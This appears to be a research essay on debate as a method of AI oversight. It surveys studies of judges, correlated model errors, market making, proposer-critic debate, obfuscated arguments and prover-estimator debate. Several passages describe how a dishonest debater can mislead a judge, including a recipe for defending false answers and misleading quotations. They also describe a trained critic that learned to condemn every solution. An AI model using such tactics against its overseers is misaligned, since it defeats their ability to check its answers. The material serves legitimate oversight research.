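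The hospital could have people responsible for the patients set the limit before the debate. The debaters shouldn't set it, because if both plans exceed it, both debaters benefit from arguing that it is too strict. Whoever sets the limit would also have to decide what to measure. A limit on the chance of any death would treat a 2% chance that one patient dies the same as a 2% chance that everyone in intensive care dies, though few people would consider them equally acceptable.

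### When the judge cannot see the harm

A limit doesn't protect against harm that the judge doesn't notice, and choosing between two plans can make this worse. Suppose a judge catches 55% of unsafe plans, the same rate at which Meta's safety model caught unsafe responses at its lower cutoff, and suppose the judge's misses are independent. Given two unsafe plans, it rejects both only 30% of the time. About half the time, it catches one and misses the other, and then it chooses the plan whose harm it missed.

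The opponent is supposed to prevent this by pointing out the harm, but it may not know about the harm, or its own plan may cause the same one. Predictions about a plan are also hard to check. Irving and colleagues note that when chance affects each step, a dishonest debater can describe a future in which every step is plausible but the outcome is very unlikely. If a plan needs ten things to go right and each independently has a 90% chance, all ten go right only 35% of the time. The opponent can answer with an equally plausible story that ends badly, but they warn that a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a reasonable prediction.

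The judge could refuse any plan that the proposer hasn't shown to be safe. This makes sense while the intruder is only copying files. Once the drug pumps are in danger, a judge who refuses every plan with possible hidden harm accepts the 30% risk that comes with doing nothing.

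## Adding more answers and more debaters

Neither of the hospital's two debaters proposed isolating the infected machines. If the hospital had used ten debaters, one might have.

Suppose each debater has a 30% chance of giving the right answer. If their errors are independent, two debaters are both wrong 49% of the time (0.7²), and five are all wrong 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If they always fail on the same questions, the figure stays at 70% however many take part. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which the debaters all succeed or fail together on 40% of questions and are independent on the rest:

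| Debaters | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, partly shared errors | All wrong, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 57% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 38% | 70% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% | 70% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 28% | 70% |

In the mixed case, adding debaters cannot bring the figure below 28%, which is 70% of the 40% of questions on which they fail together.

### How often models make the same mistakes

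Models have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models tested on four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models tested on another set, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Two debaters with the same wrong answer have nothing to dispute, so the judge may never hear an objection to it.

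Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. They call it CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and are independent, both will be right on 49% of questions and they will choose the same wrong option on 3%, so they will agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.48. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, CAPA rose with capability.

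Shared errors affect the judge as well. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to adopt someone else's wrong answer if it is prone to the same error.

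Agreement among several judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation φ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

Kohli measured φ at 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine unanimous independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed on many items.

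Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Adding a weaker model may therefore bring more variety than adding another strong one, although more of its answers will be wrong.

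A group can also choose the wrong answer when some of its members have the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

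### Tournaments

A judge could try to find the right answer through a series of debates. In a knockout, the judge pairs off the answers for debate, then pairs off the winners, until one remains. In a round robin, the judge hears a debate between every pair of answers and picks the answer with the most wins. With eight answers, a knockout takes 7 debates and a round robin takes 28.

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) proves when a knockout helps. Let *p* be the chance that an answer entering a round is right, and *c* the chance that a right answer beats a wrong one. If the answers are independent, the chance that a winner of that round is right is

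*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*c*

The first term covers pairs in which both answers are right, and the second covers pairs with one right answer. Pairs of wrong answers add nothing, whichever one the judge picks. If *p* starts at 30% and *c* is 80%, the chance that a surviving answer is right rises to 43%, 57% and 72% over the three rounds needed for eight answers. With the partly shared errors from the opening table, the final figure is only 55%. If *c* is below 50%, each round lowers the chance.

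Both kinds of tournament compare more answers, but still only with each other. An answer can win all seven of its debates in a round robin and still be wrong, if the other seven answers are wrong too. A round robin does keep a single bad verdict from eliminating a right answer, but with eight answers it takes four times as many debates as a knockout.

More answers also make the judge more likely to encounter a persuasive wrong one. Suppose one answer in 50 is wrong but so convincing that the judge prefers it to the right one. The chance of including at least one such answer is 4% with two answers and 48% with 32.

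Irving and colleagues considered a different way to use many agents, with a new pair at each step of the debate. The judge sees every statement and decides which agent won each pair. An agent at step 7 has no reason to defend a mistake from step 2, so it could dismiss both Alaska and Bali and suggest Hawaii. But the judge has to make many more rulings, and each one still compares two statements. Ruling on a statement in the middle of a debate can also be harder than judging the whole debate.

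### A debater who defends "none of these"

Another option is to add a debater who argues that all the proposed answers are wrong. If one debater says Einstein won his second Nobel Prize in 1925 and another says 1929, only this third debater gains by pointing out that there was no second prize.

If answers A and B can't both be right, exactly one of "A", "B" and "none of these" is true. In the earlier example, a judge who has to consider all three can no longer ignore the 93% chance that both answers are wrong. But the verdict can still be relative, because the most likely of the three claims may be more likely false than true. For example, A could win with a probability of 40%, against 35% for B and 25% for "none of these". To decide whether A is right, the judge would have to compare it with "not A", which here has a probability of 60%.

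The extra debater also adds work because it has to show a flaw in every answer, so with ten answers the judge must follow ten objections. It could try to win by spreading general doubt. Because it is rewarded for defending "none of these", it will argue for that even when one of the answers is right.

### Letting both debaters give the same answer

Requiring debaters to give different answers can make one or both of them answer wrongly, as with the pair who had to say 95 and 105 when the answer was 100. Letting them agree avoids this but can leave them with nothing to argue about.

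In 2026, researchers rebuilt the digit game to study this problem. They divided each image into 36 cells, had the debaters reveal four, and trained the judge on the evidence the debaters selected. Under one rule, the second debater named a digit after hearing the first debater's claim. It often did best by naming the same digit, and then neither debater had any reason to reveal useful cells. With two turns, the first debater's digit was right 94% of the time, but a judge who saw only the cells was right 58% of the time, slightly less often than an ordinary judge shown random cells (61%).

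The researchers then let the second debater name its digit only after all the cells were visible. This gave it an incentive to reveal cells that counted against the first debater's claim, and the judge's accuracy rose to 88%. When the judge could also see the claimed digits, it learned mostly to accept the first debater's claim, and the choice of rule made little difference.

This change adds little judging effort and gives the second debater a reason to test an answer even if it ends up agreeing. But if both debaters believe the same wrong answer and can't find evidence against it, the judge hears two debaters support a false claim and has no other answer to compare it with. The researchers recommend asking judges how likely each answer is to be correct instead of who won, which requires an absolute verdict.

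### Market making

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, does without a winner. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that the judge will eventually answer yes.
2. Another model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that estimate.
3. The predictor reads the argument and revises its estimate.
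4. The two models repeat this until the estimate stops changing. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade on the probability of an event. A trader who can influence the event profits most by moving its probability far from the current price. If the price remains stable, no available action would change it much. In Hubinger's version, the actions are arguments and the price is the predictor's estimate of what the judge will think.

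For an open question, the predictor gives a probability to every answer the judge might reach. It could give Sydney 5% and Toronto 2%, leaving 93% for other cities. Hubinger argues that debate considers only the two most convincing positions, while market making considers every position that might convince the judge. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language models that trade by adding evidence and updating a shared probability.

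So market making produces an absolute judgment, but that judgment is a prediction of what the judge will believe. Hubinger acknowledges that the process could settle on a falsehood if false arguments convince the judge more than true ones. It could also settle on a falsehood if the adversary never finds the argument for the right answer. The adversary must also be myopic, meaning it optimizes only for the current step. Otherwise, it could earn more reward by releasing information in tiny pieces.

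One reader objected that market making requires too much work from the judge. If the judge can add only two numbers at a time, a debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers can be reduced to one addition after ten halvings, but market making would require the judge to do about 1,000 additions. Hubinger replied that an argument could include the predictor's totals for the two halves, leaving the judge one addition to check. The reader answered that the judge would then be relying on predictions that may be wrong and could support one another in a circle. For example, the adversary could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, then defend that prediction by citing "8 − 5 = 2". The estimate might also never settle, if for every answer there is some argument that would persuade the judge to reject it.

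### Limiting the search for persuasive answers

The researchers who rebuilt the digit game also tested quantilizers as a way to protect a judge from persuasive falsehoods. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks one at random from the best few, whereas an ordinary optimizer always takes the top one. If it picks from the best tenth of a model's usual answers, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as before. A misleading answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts would then be picked at most 1% of the time, however convincing it is.

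In these experiments, the judge had learned from randomly chosen cells and didn't adapt to the debaters. A single consultant chose a digit and the cells to support it. As the researchers let it pick from fewer and better options, it claimed the right digit less often, because it got better at finding cells that fooled the judge. Across six sets of images, its accuracy was 3 to 23 percentage points lower with fully optimized choices than with random ones. In quantilized debate, where both debaters chose their cells this way, accuracy at full optimization was between 4 points below and 2 points above the level for random choices.

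The opponent therefore kept the first debater from exploiting the judge but did little else. At matched strength, debate beat random evidence by at most 2.9 points. When the researchers trained the judge on the debaters' own choices, debate did not do meaningfully better than consultancy. They warn that random evidence is unusually informative in pictures of digits, whereas a few random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it. The right digit was also always available to the debaters, so these results don't show what happens when neither can find it.

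### Working towards agreement

Jiang and colleagues had the models cooperate instead of compete. In their method, disagreement resolution, two models answer a question separately. If their answers differ, each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model judges the result.

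Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had started out right. Average accuracy across 12 conditions was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions and helped the weakest judges most. But on average the judge would have done slightly better by always accepting the first answer of whichever model was more accurate.

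The judge also checked very little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on each dataset, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Most of its errors must therefore have come from what Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, in which the model that was right switches to the other model's wrong answer.

If both models start out wrong, the formal rules guarantee failure, because each model can only keep its own answer or take the other's. They can agree on Sydney or on Toronto, but never on Canberra. A judge that accepts almost every agreed answer would then almost always accept a wrong one. The method needs little judging because it relies so heavily on the two models.

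### When nobody starts out right

Other researchers study multi-agent discussion, in which several models read one another's answers, revise their own and usually choose a final answer by vote. The models can often propose new answers, so in principle they could reach the right one even if they all start out wrong.

Theory gives little reason to expect this. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two mathematical accounts of such discussions. One is a proof that discussion can beat a simple vote if a correct answer is present at the start. In the other, discussion leaves the average probability of the right answer unchanged.

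*When Debate Helps* (2026) measured how often discussion recovers the right answer on five benchmarks. When at least one model began with the right answer but lost the initial vote, ordinary discussion ended on the right answer 53% of the time. When no model began with the right answer, discussion reached it 10% of the time. At least one model began with the right answer on 83% of questions, so discussion produced a right answer that no model had at the start on fewer than 2% of all questions.

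Debaters that all start with a wrong answer sometimes recover. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a case in which one of three such models changed its answer in the second round and the group reached the right conclusion. Recovery may be easier when an answer has several parts. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which models had to work out which characters always lie, always tell the truth or can do either. The models discussed one character at a time. With four characters, the share of puzzles that the group solved completely rose from 17% to 69%. Some of this gain may come from models combining partly correct solutions, though a strong model that began with the full solution could also have persuaded the others.

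In the same study, models in a wrong majority usually kept their answer. Two of the stronger models corrected themselves in 34% and 30% of such cases, and a weak model did so in under 4%. The group's final accuracy depended most on these corrections.

More often, discussion makes a group more united without making it right. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), after three rounds, models unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 24% of the questions on which they had first disagreed. In one test in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a group of Qwen models reached 90% consensus but ended with 61% accuracy. A group using a different model ended up wrong on 238 problems. Some members had been right in the first round of discussion on about half of these problems, and none had on the rest.

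Longer debates make agreement even less informative. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94–99% of groups that began divided were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% when the models reflected on their answers instead. The group usually settled on the answer that most members had given at the start, whether or not it was right. If nearly every debate ends in agreement, a judge can't use agreement to tell the right groups from the wrong ones. The models' separate first answers are more useful, because a split among them shows that some of the models are wrong.

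## Checking the winning answer on its own

An answer that wins a debate, a tournament or a discussion has only done better than the other answers. The judge can add a second stage to check whether it is right. For example, if Melbourne beats Sydney in a debate over which is the capital of Australia, the judge then drops Sydney and asks whether Melbourne is the capital.

A debate can also help check the winning answer if a critic simply denies it. One side must then be right, even if nobody has thought of the correct answer, Canberra.

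### What the second debate adds

A critic has no answer of its own to defend, so it can refute the claim that Einstein won his second Nobel Prize in 1925 by pointing out that he won only one. A critic of a single hospital plan would also have good reason to mention the patient monitors that both plans would take offline.

The main remaining danger is that the critic misses the flaw in a wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 answers have won their first debate and 200 of them are right. In the second debate, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That makes 180 right answers and 240 wrong ones, so 43% of the accepted answers are right. If a better critic gets the judge to accept only 20% of the wrong answers, that share rises to 53%. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the judge could accept at most 2.5% of the wrong ones.

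People are also tempted to try another answer after a rejection. If they try up to five wrong answers in turn, and the judge has an independent 20% chance of accepting each, the judge accepts one of them 67% of the time.

An absolute verdict also needs a clear question. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had debaters argue about which answer was better, because it is often unclear whether a claim counts as true. Their example is "The King of France is bald", when France has no king. "Is Bali the best place to go?" could be unclear in a similar way, unlike "Does this program pass its tests?"

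### The May 2026 experiment

Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate in May 2026 on questions of the clear kind. Their debates went as follows:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it, reasons about it and declares that it agrees or disagrees.
3. The two exchange speeches for two rounds, writing at the same time. Neither can change sides.
4. The judge, who sees the task and the whole exchange, rules the solution correct or incorrect.

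They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. In June they added olympiad-style mathematics.

They scored judges by macro-F1. For "correct" verdicts, F1 combines the share of accepted solutions that are right with the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. A second F1 does the same for "incorrect" verdicts, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it never rejects a wrong solution and its second F1 is therefore 0.

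| Task | Debater | Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
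| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The May study covered the five pairings on puzzles and programs. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 to 15.7 points with the Gemini, Claude and larger Qwen models, and made no significant difference with the other two pairings. Where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The Gemini 3 Flash result is particularly encouraging because that model could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself.

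The size of debate's gain depends on how well consultancy does. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the larger Qwen models' gain on programs fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because consultancy did better. On mathematics, consultancy did so badly that debate could beat it without helping the judge much. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher on mathematics with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well when it saw only the solution.

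One reader also objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because debate judges accept and reject more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points in the three successful pairings from May and by 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two from the mathematics tests. So the gains are real, though smaller than those in macro-F1.

The speeches after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges of full debates 94–99% of the time. A single independent critique therefore seems to be enough to check one finished answer. Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

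### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was with the solution alone, and the judge had to check the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. In the two failed pairings from May, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge. In every pairing, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

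Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts from each pairing to see whether judges checked anything. When the verdict was right, the judges in the successful pairings had worked through the problem themselves in 78–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% under debate. After a critic had spoken, it mostly reported what each side had argued.

But a judge can work through a problem and still follow the critic. In the successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. In the June update, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since critics tend to fail on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", even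 though their prompts told it to verify the solution for itself. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

This matters when both debaters are wrong because the critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, not by inventing objections. When the proposer and critic both miss the flaw, a judge who follows the critic misses it too. The judge and critic also came from the same company in every pairing, and correlated errors make the judge less likely to notice what the critic overlooked.

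### Why the February result was worse

The same group's February study found that debate usually made verdicts less accurate, including in five of the eight conditions with a single solution. Judging one solution instead of two therefore can't be the whole reason for the improvement.

Stronger judges are a more likely reason. Qwen3-4B judged in both studies, and its verdicts were never significantly better with debate than with consultancy. But the tasks, prompts and main measure also changed, and the Gemini and Claude models worked only on puzzles, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The later results also don't explain why the February judge accepted so many pairs of wrong programs, since the later judges never had to rule on two rival solutions.

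### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic can also know that an answer is wrong but be unable to show where the error is. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments in which only a few steps are false and neither debater knows which ones.

They illustrate it with a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge, can be split into smaller factors. The honest debater says yes, because a reliable test shows that the number isn't prime, though the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims is false. But if the honest debater could always tell which, it could keep narrowing the range until it had factored the number, and nobody knows how to do that for a number this large.

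The dishonest debater can meanwhile say that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake, and that it can't find the mistake either. Spot checks hardly help the judge. If one step in a 500-step argument is false, the argument will still pass ten random checks 98% of the time, almost as often as a sound argument, which always passes.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could argue that its proof is much easier to check than the factoring claim. Their experiments with people worried them more. They give a recipe for defending a false answer:

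1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer.
3. Repeat this many times.

If the answer is wrong, about five of ten such subclaims will be false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if it were wrong, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

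The obfuscation can be unintentional. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer may know no more than the reviewer about where they are.

### Prover-estimator debate

The paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes that the critic should no longer have to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The proposer becomes the "prover" and the critic the "estimator". The corrected version from July 2026 works like this:

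1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw picks yes or no with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
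4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the main claim. If it differs from the earlier one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, the human judge rules on it, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was and in which direction.

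The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator first says 70% and the prover says "too high". If the estimator's later probabilities imply 50%, the prover gains 0.2 times the weight of that round.

Suppose both sides know that a number is the product of two different primes, but neither can factor it. The prover says the number is prime, splits the range up to its square root into ten parts, and claims of each part that it contains no factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero.

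These estimates are consistent with the estimator's view that the number isn't prime. The prover can't exploit them either, because whichever claim it picks is true about 90% of the time, as the estimator said. The estimator therefore wins without finding the factor.

### The stability assumption

The protocol has to reward a truthful prover as well as defeat a lying one, which requires stable arguments. Suppose each subclaim's probability is wrong by at most ε. In a stable argument, the chance that these errors change the conclusion is at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

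The paper's example is a review of studies in which two thirds find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be true is much more fragile. If one step is false and nobody knows which, each step is still 99% likely to be true, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 100.

ρ also sets the rewards, which grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next. With ρ = 4 and three scoring rounds, the first reward is worth 1/64 and the later rounds have weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. A lying estimator must eventually tell the truth or face the human judge, and a truthful prover then gains more than it has lost so far.

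If *d* is the number of times the debate moves down to a subclaim, the theorem gives two limits:

- A truthful prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover, some estimator with not much more computing power can hold the average reward to P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error.

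With the numbers above, a prover that is always right can earn at least 1/64, and one that is right 60% of the time can be limited to about 0.6/64. Developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether it usually gives right answers, even if neither side can find the truth. Choosing a winner between two answers doesn't give them this measure. But an average over many questions doesn't show whether any one answer is right.

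A prover with only an unstable argument loses even if it is right. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 small steps, reached by splitting it ten ways at each of three levels. An estimator can defeat the prover by acting as if exactly one unidentified step were false and giving each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so a truthful prover gains about a thousandth of the largest reward, which is too little to train on. The estimator would give the same numbers if one step really were false, so the protocol can't tell the two cases apart. It rejects both, leaving people without a usable answer.

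Beth Barnes praised the theory in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. Barnes had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but the method rejects both. Irving agreed and added that the prover and estimator need similar knowledge and abilities, because a much stronger prover could hide things from the estimator, and that systematic bias in the human judgments could break the method.

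Stable arguments may also be rare. The 2025 version showed how to build them from many independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, points out that nobody can confirm the pieces are independent by asking the judge. For example, ten studies that used the same faulty instrument would count as ten pieces of evidence but could all be wrong for the same reason.

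It is also unclear whether models can learn to play the game. In a sample debate from Guan and Hou's experiment, the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%, even though it had the relevant text. Guan and Hou didn't test the protocol against hidden flaws.

### Answers chosen to please the judge

Checking one answer at a time doesn't stop a model from learning what the judge likes. When Arcadia Alignment favoured the solutions that a weak judge liked, accuracy fell on programming tasks and even on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on visual puzzles, though the test used only 28 questions.

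A critic counteracted the fall on both tasks. A rebuttal from the proposer then helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. The Lean task was somewhat artificial, since the judge had to guess whether a proof would compile, which could have been checked by running Lean.

One of the programming debates also shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The task was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. The proposer had found a formula that fitted the sample case. It gives 6 for a star with two arms of one point each. One critic worked out this case by hand and also got 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critic got 4 and called it a counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

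The correct number is 5. The first move reaches one end. From there, each two-move trip through the centre has a 50% chance of reaching the other end, so getting there takes four more moves on average. The formula is therefore wrong and the judge was right to reject it, but the counterexample that persuaded the judge was also wrong. A short simulation would have been more reliable than either critic.

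Training can also make a critic too harsh. In a 2026 training run on mathematics problems, a Qwen critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, sometimes after first saying that the solution looked correct. As a result, the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected more and more right answers. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, so a debate can be useful for training even when its verdicts are a poor guide to which answers to accept. This was a single run with a weak judge.

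### Quotations and limited fact checks

Some checks don't need an honest debater. The simplest is to verify quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a program compared each quotation with the source text and marked whether it matched, so neither debater could pass off an invented quotation as verified.

A verified quotation can still mislead. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Her brother claimed that she had sold the house." A debater can accurately quote "she had sold the house" and leave out that this was her brother's claim. The program also doesn't check whether the quotation is relevant or whether the source is right.

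Giving a judge a few fact checks can even make things worse. A 2026 experiment used 106 questions about fictional worlds that only the debaters had read about. The judge could ask another model whether the text supported particular claims. One debater always had the right answer, and the table gives the share of debates that the dishonest one won:

| Fact checks allowed | Larger judge (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
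|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. With only a few checks, it often asked about a true or nearly true statement from the honest debater and got a "no", for example because one minor detail wasn't in the text. The smaller judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant from the dishonest debater and then trusted that side. If both debaters were wrong, each could offer true but irrelevant statements for the judge to confirm.

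### Tests and trained verifiers

Running a program on test cases doesn't depend on anyone's honesty either. If both debaters' programs fail, both lose. But tests cover only some inputs, so a program that fails on one input in 1,000 will pass 50 random tests about 95% of the time.

Passing the tests also means little if they don't match what people wanted. Debate transcripts helped Elasky and colleagues find many such mismatches in BigCodeBench, the programming benchmark they repaired for the February study. They later abandoned several sets of problems because too many labels were wrong. In such cases a critic can be right to disagree with the answer key, so they recommend using tests, judges and critics together.

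Prover-verifier games are meant to train a dependable checker. On problems with known answers, a prover model writes solutions and a smaller verifier model learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. Some provers try to get wrong solutions past the verifier, which gives it practice at catching them. Elasky and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and co-authors, who used such a game to make solutions easier to follow.

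The verifier doesn't need an honest opponent. In an interactive proof, the verifier is guaranteed to reject any false claim with high probability, but this verifier has no such guarantee. It may also do worse on problems unlike those it was trained on. Elasky and colleagues point out that these games reward reasoning that is easy to check, and such reasoning can still reach a false conclusion.

### Machine-checked proofs

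A formal proof is the strongest of these checks. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to read in full. Two days later, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody had yet understood it. By then, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

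They relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. Is the formal statement right? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the one in Mathlib.
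4. Is the proof valid? Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but this is little cause for concern because the checkers are ordinary programs and many other people ran them too.

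So nobody had to trust Alpöge, Claude or an opponent. If two debaters had each submitted a faulty proof, a working checker would have rejected both. But the rejections would have shown only that those proofs failed, and the hypothesis could still have been true.

Running the proof checkers couldn't settle Buzzard's first question, because they test whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether the statement means what people intended. The statement's meaning was unusually easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement well over a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

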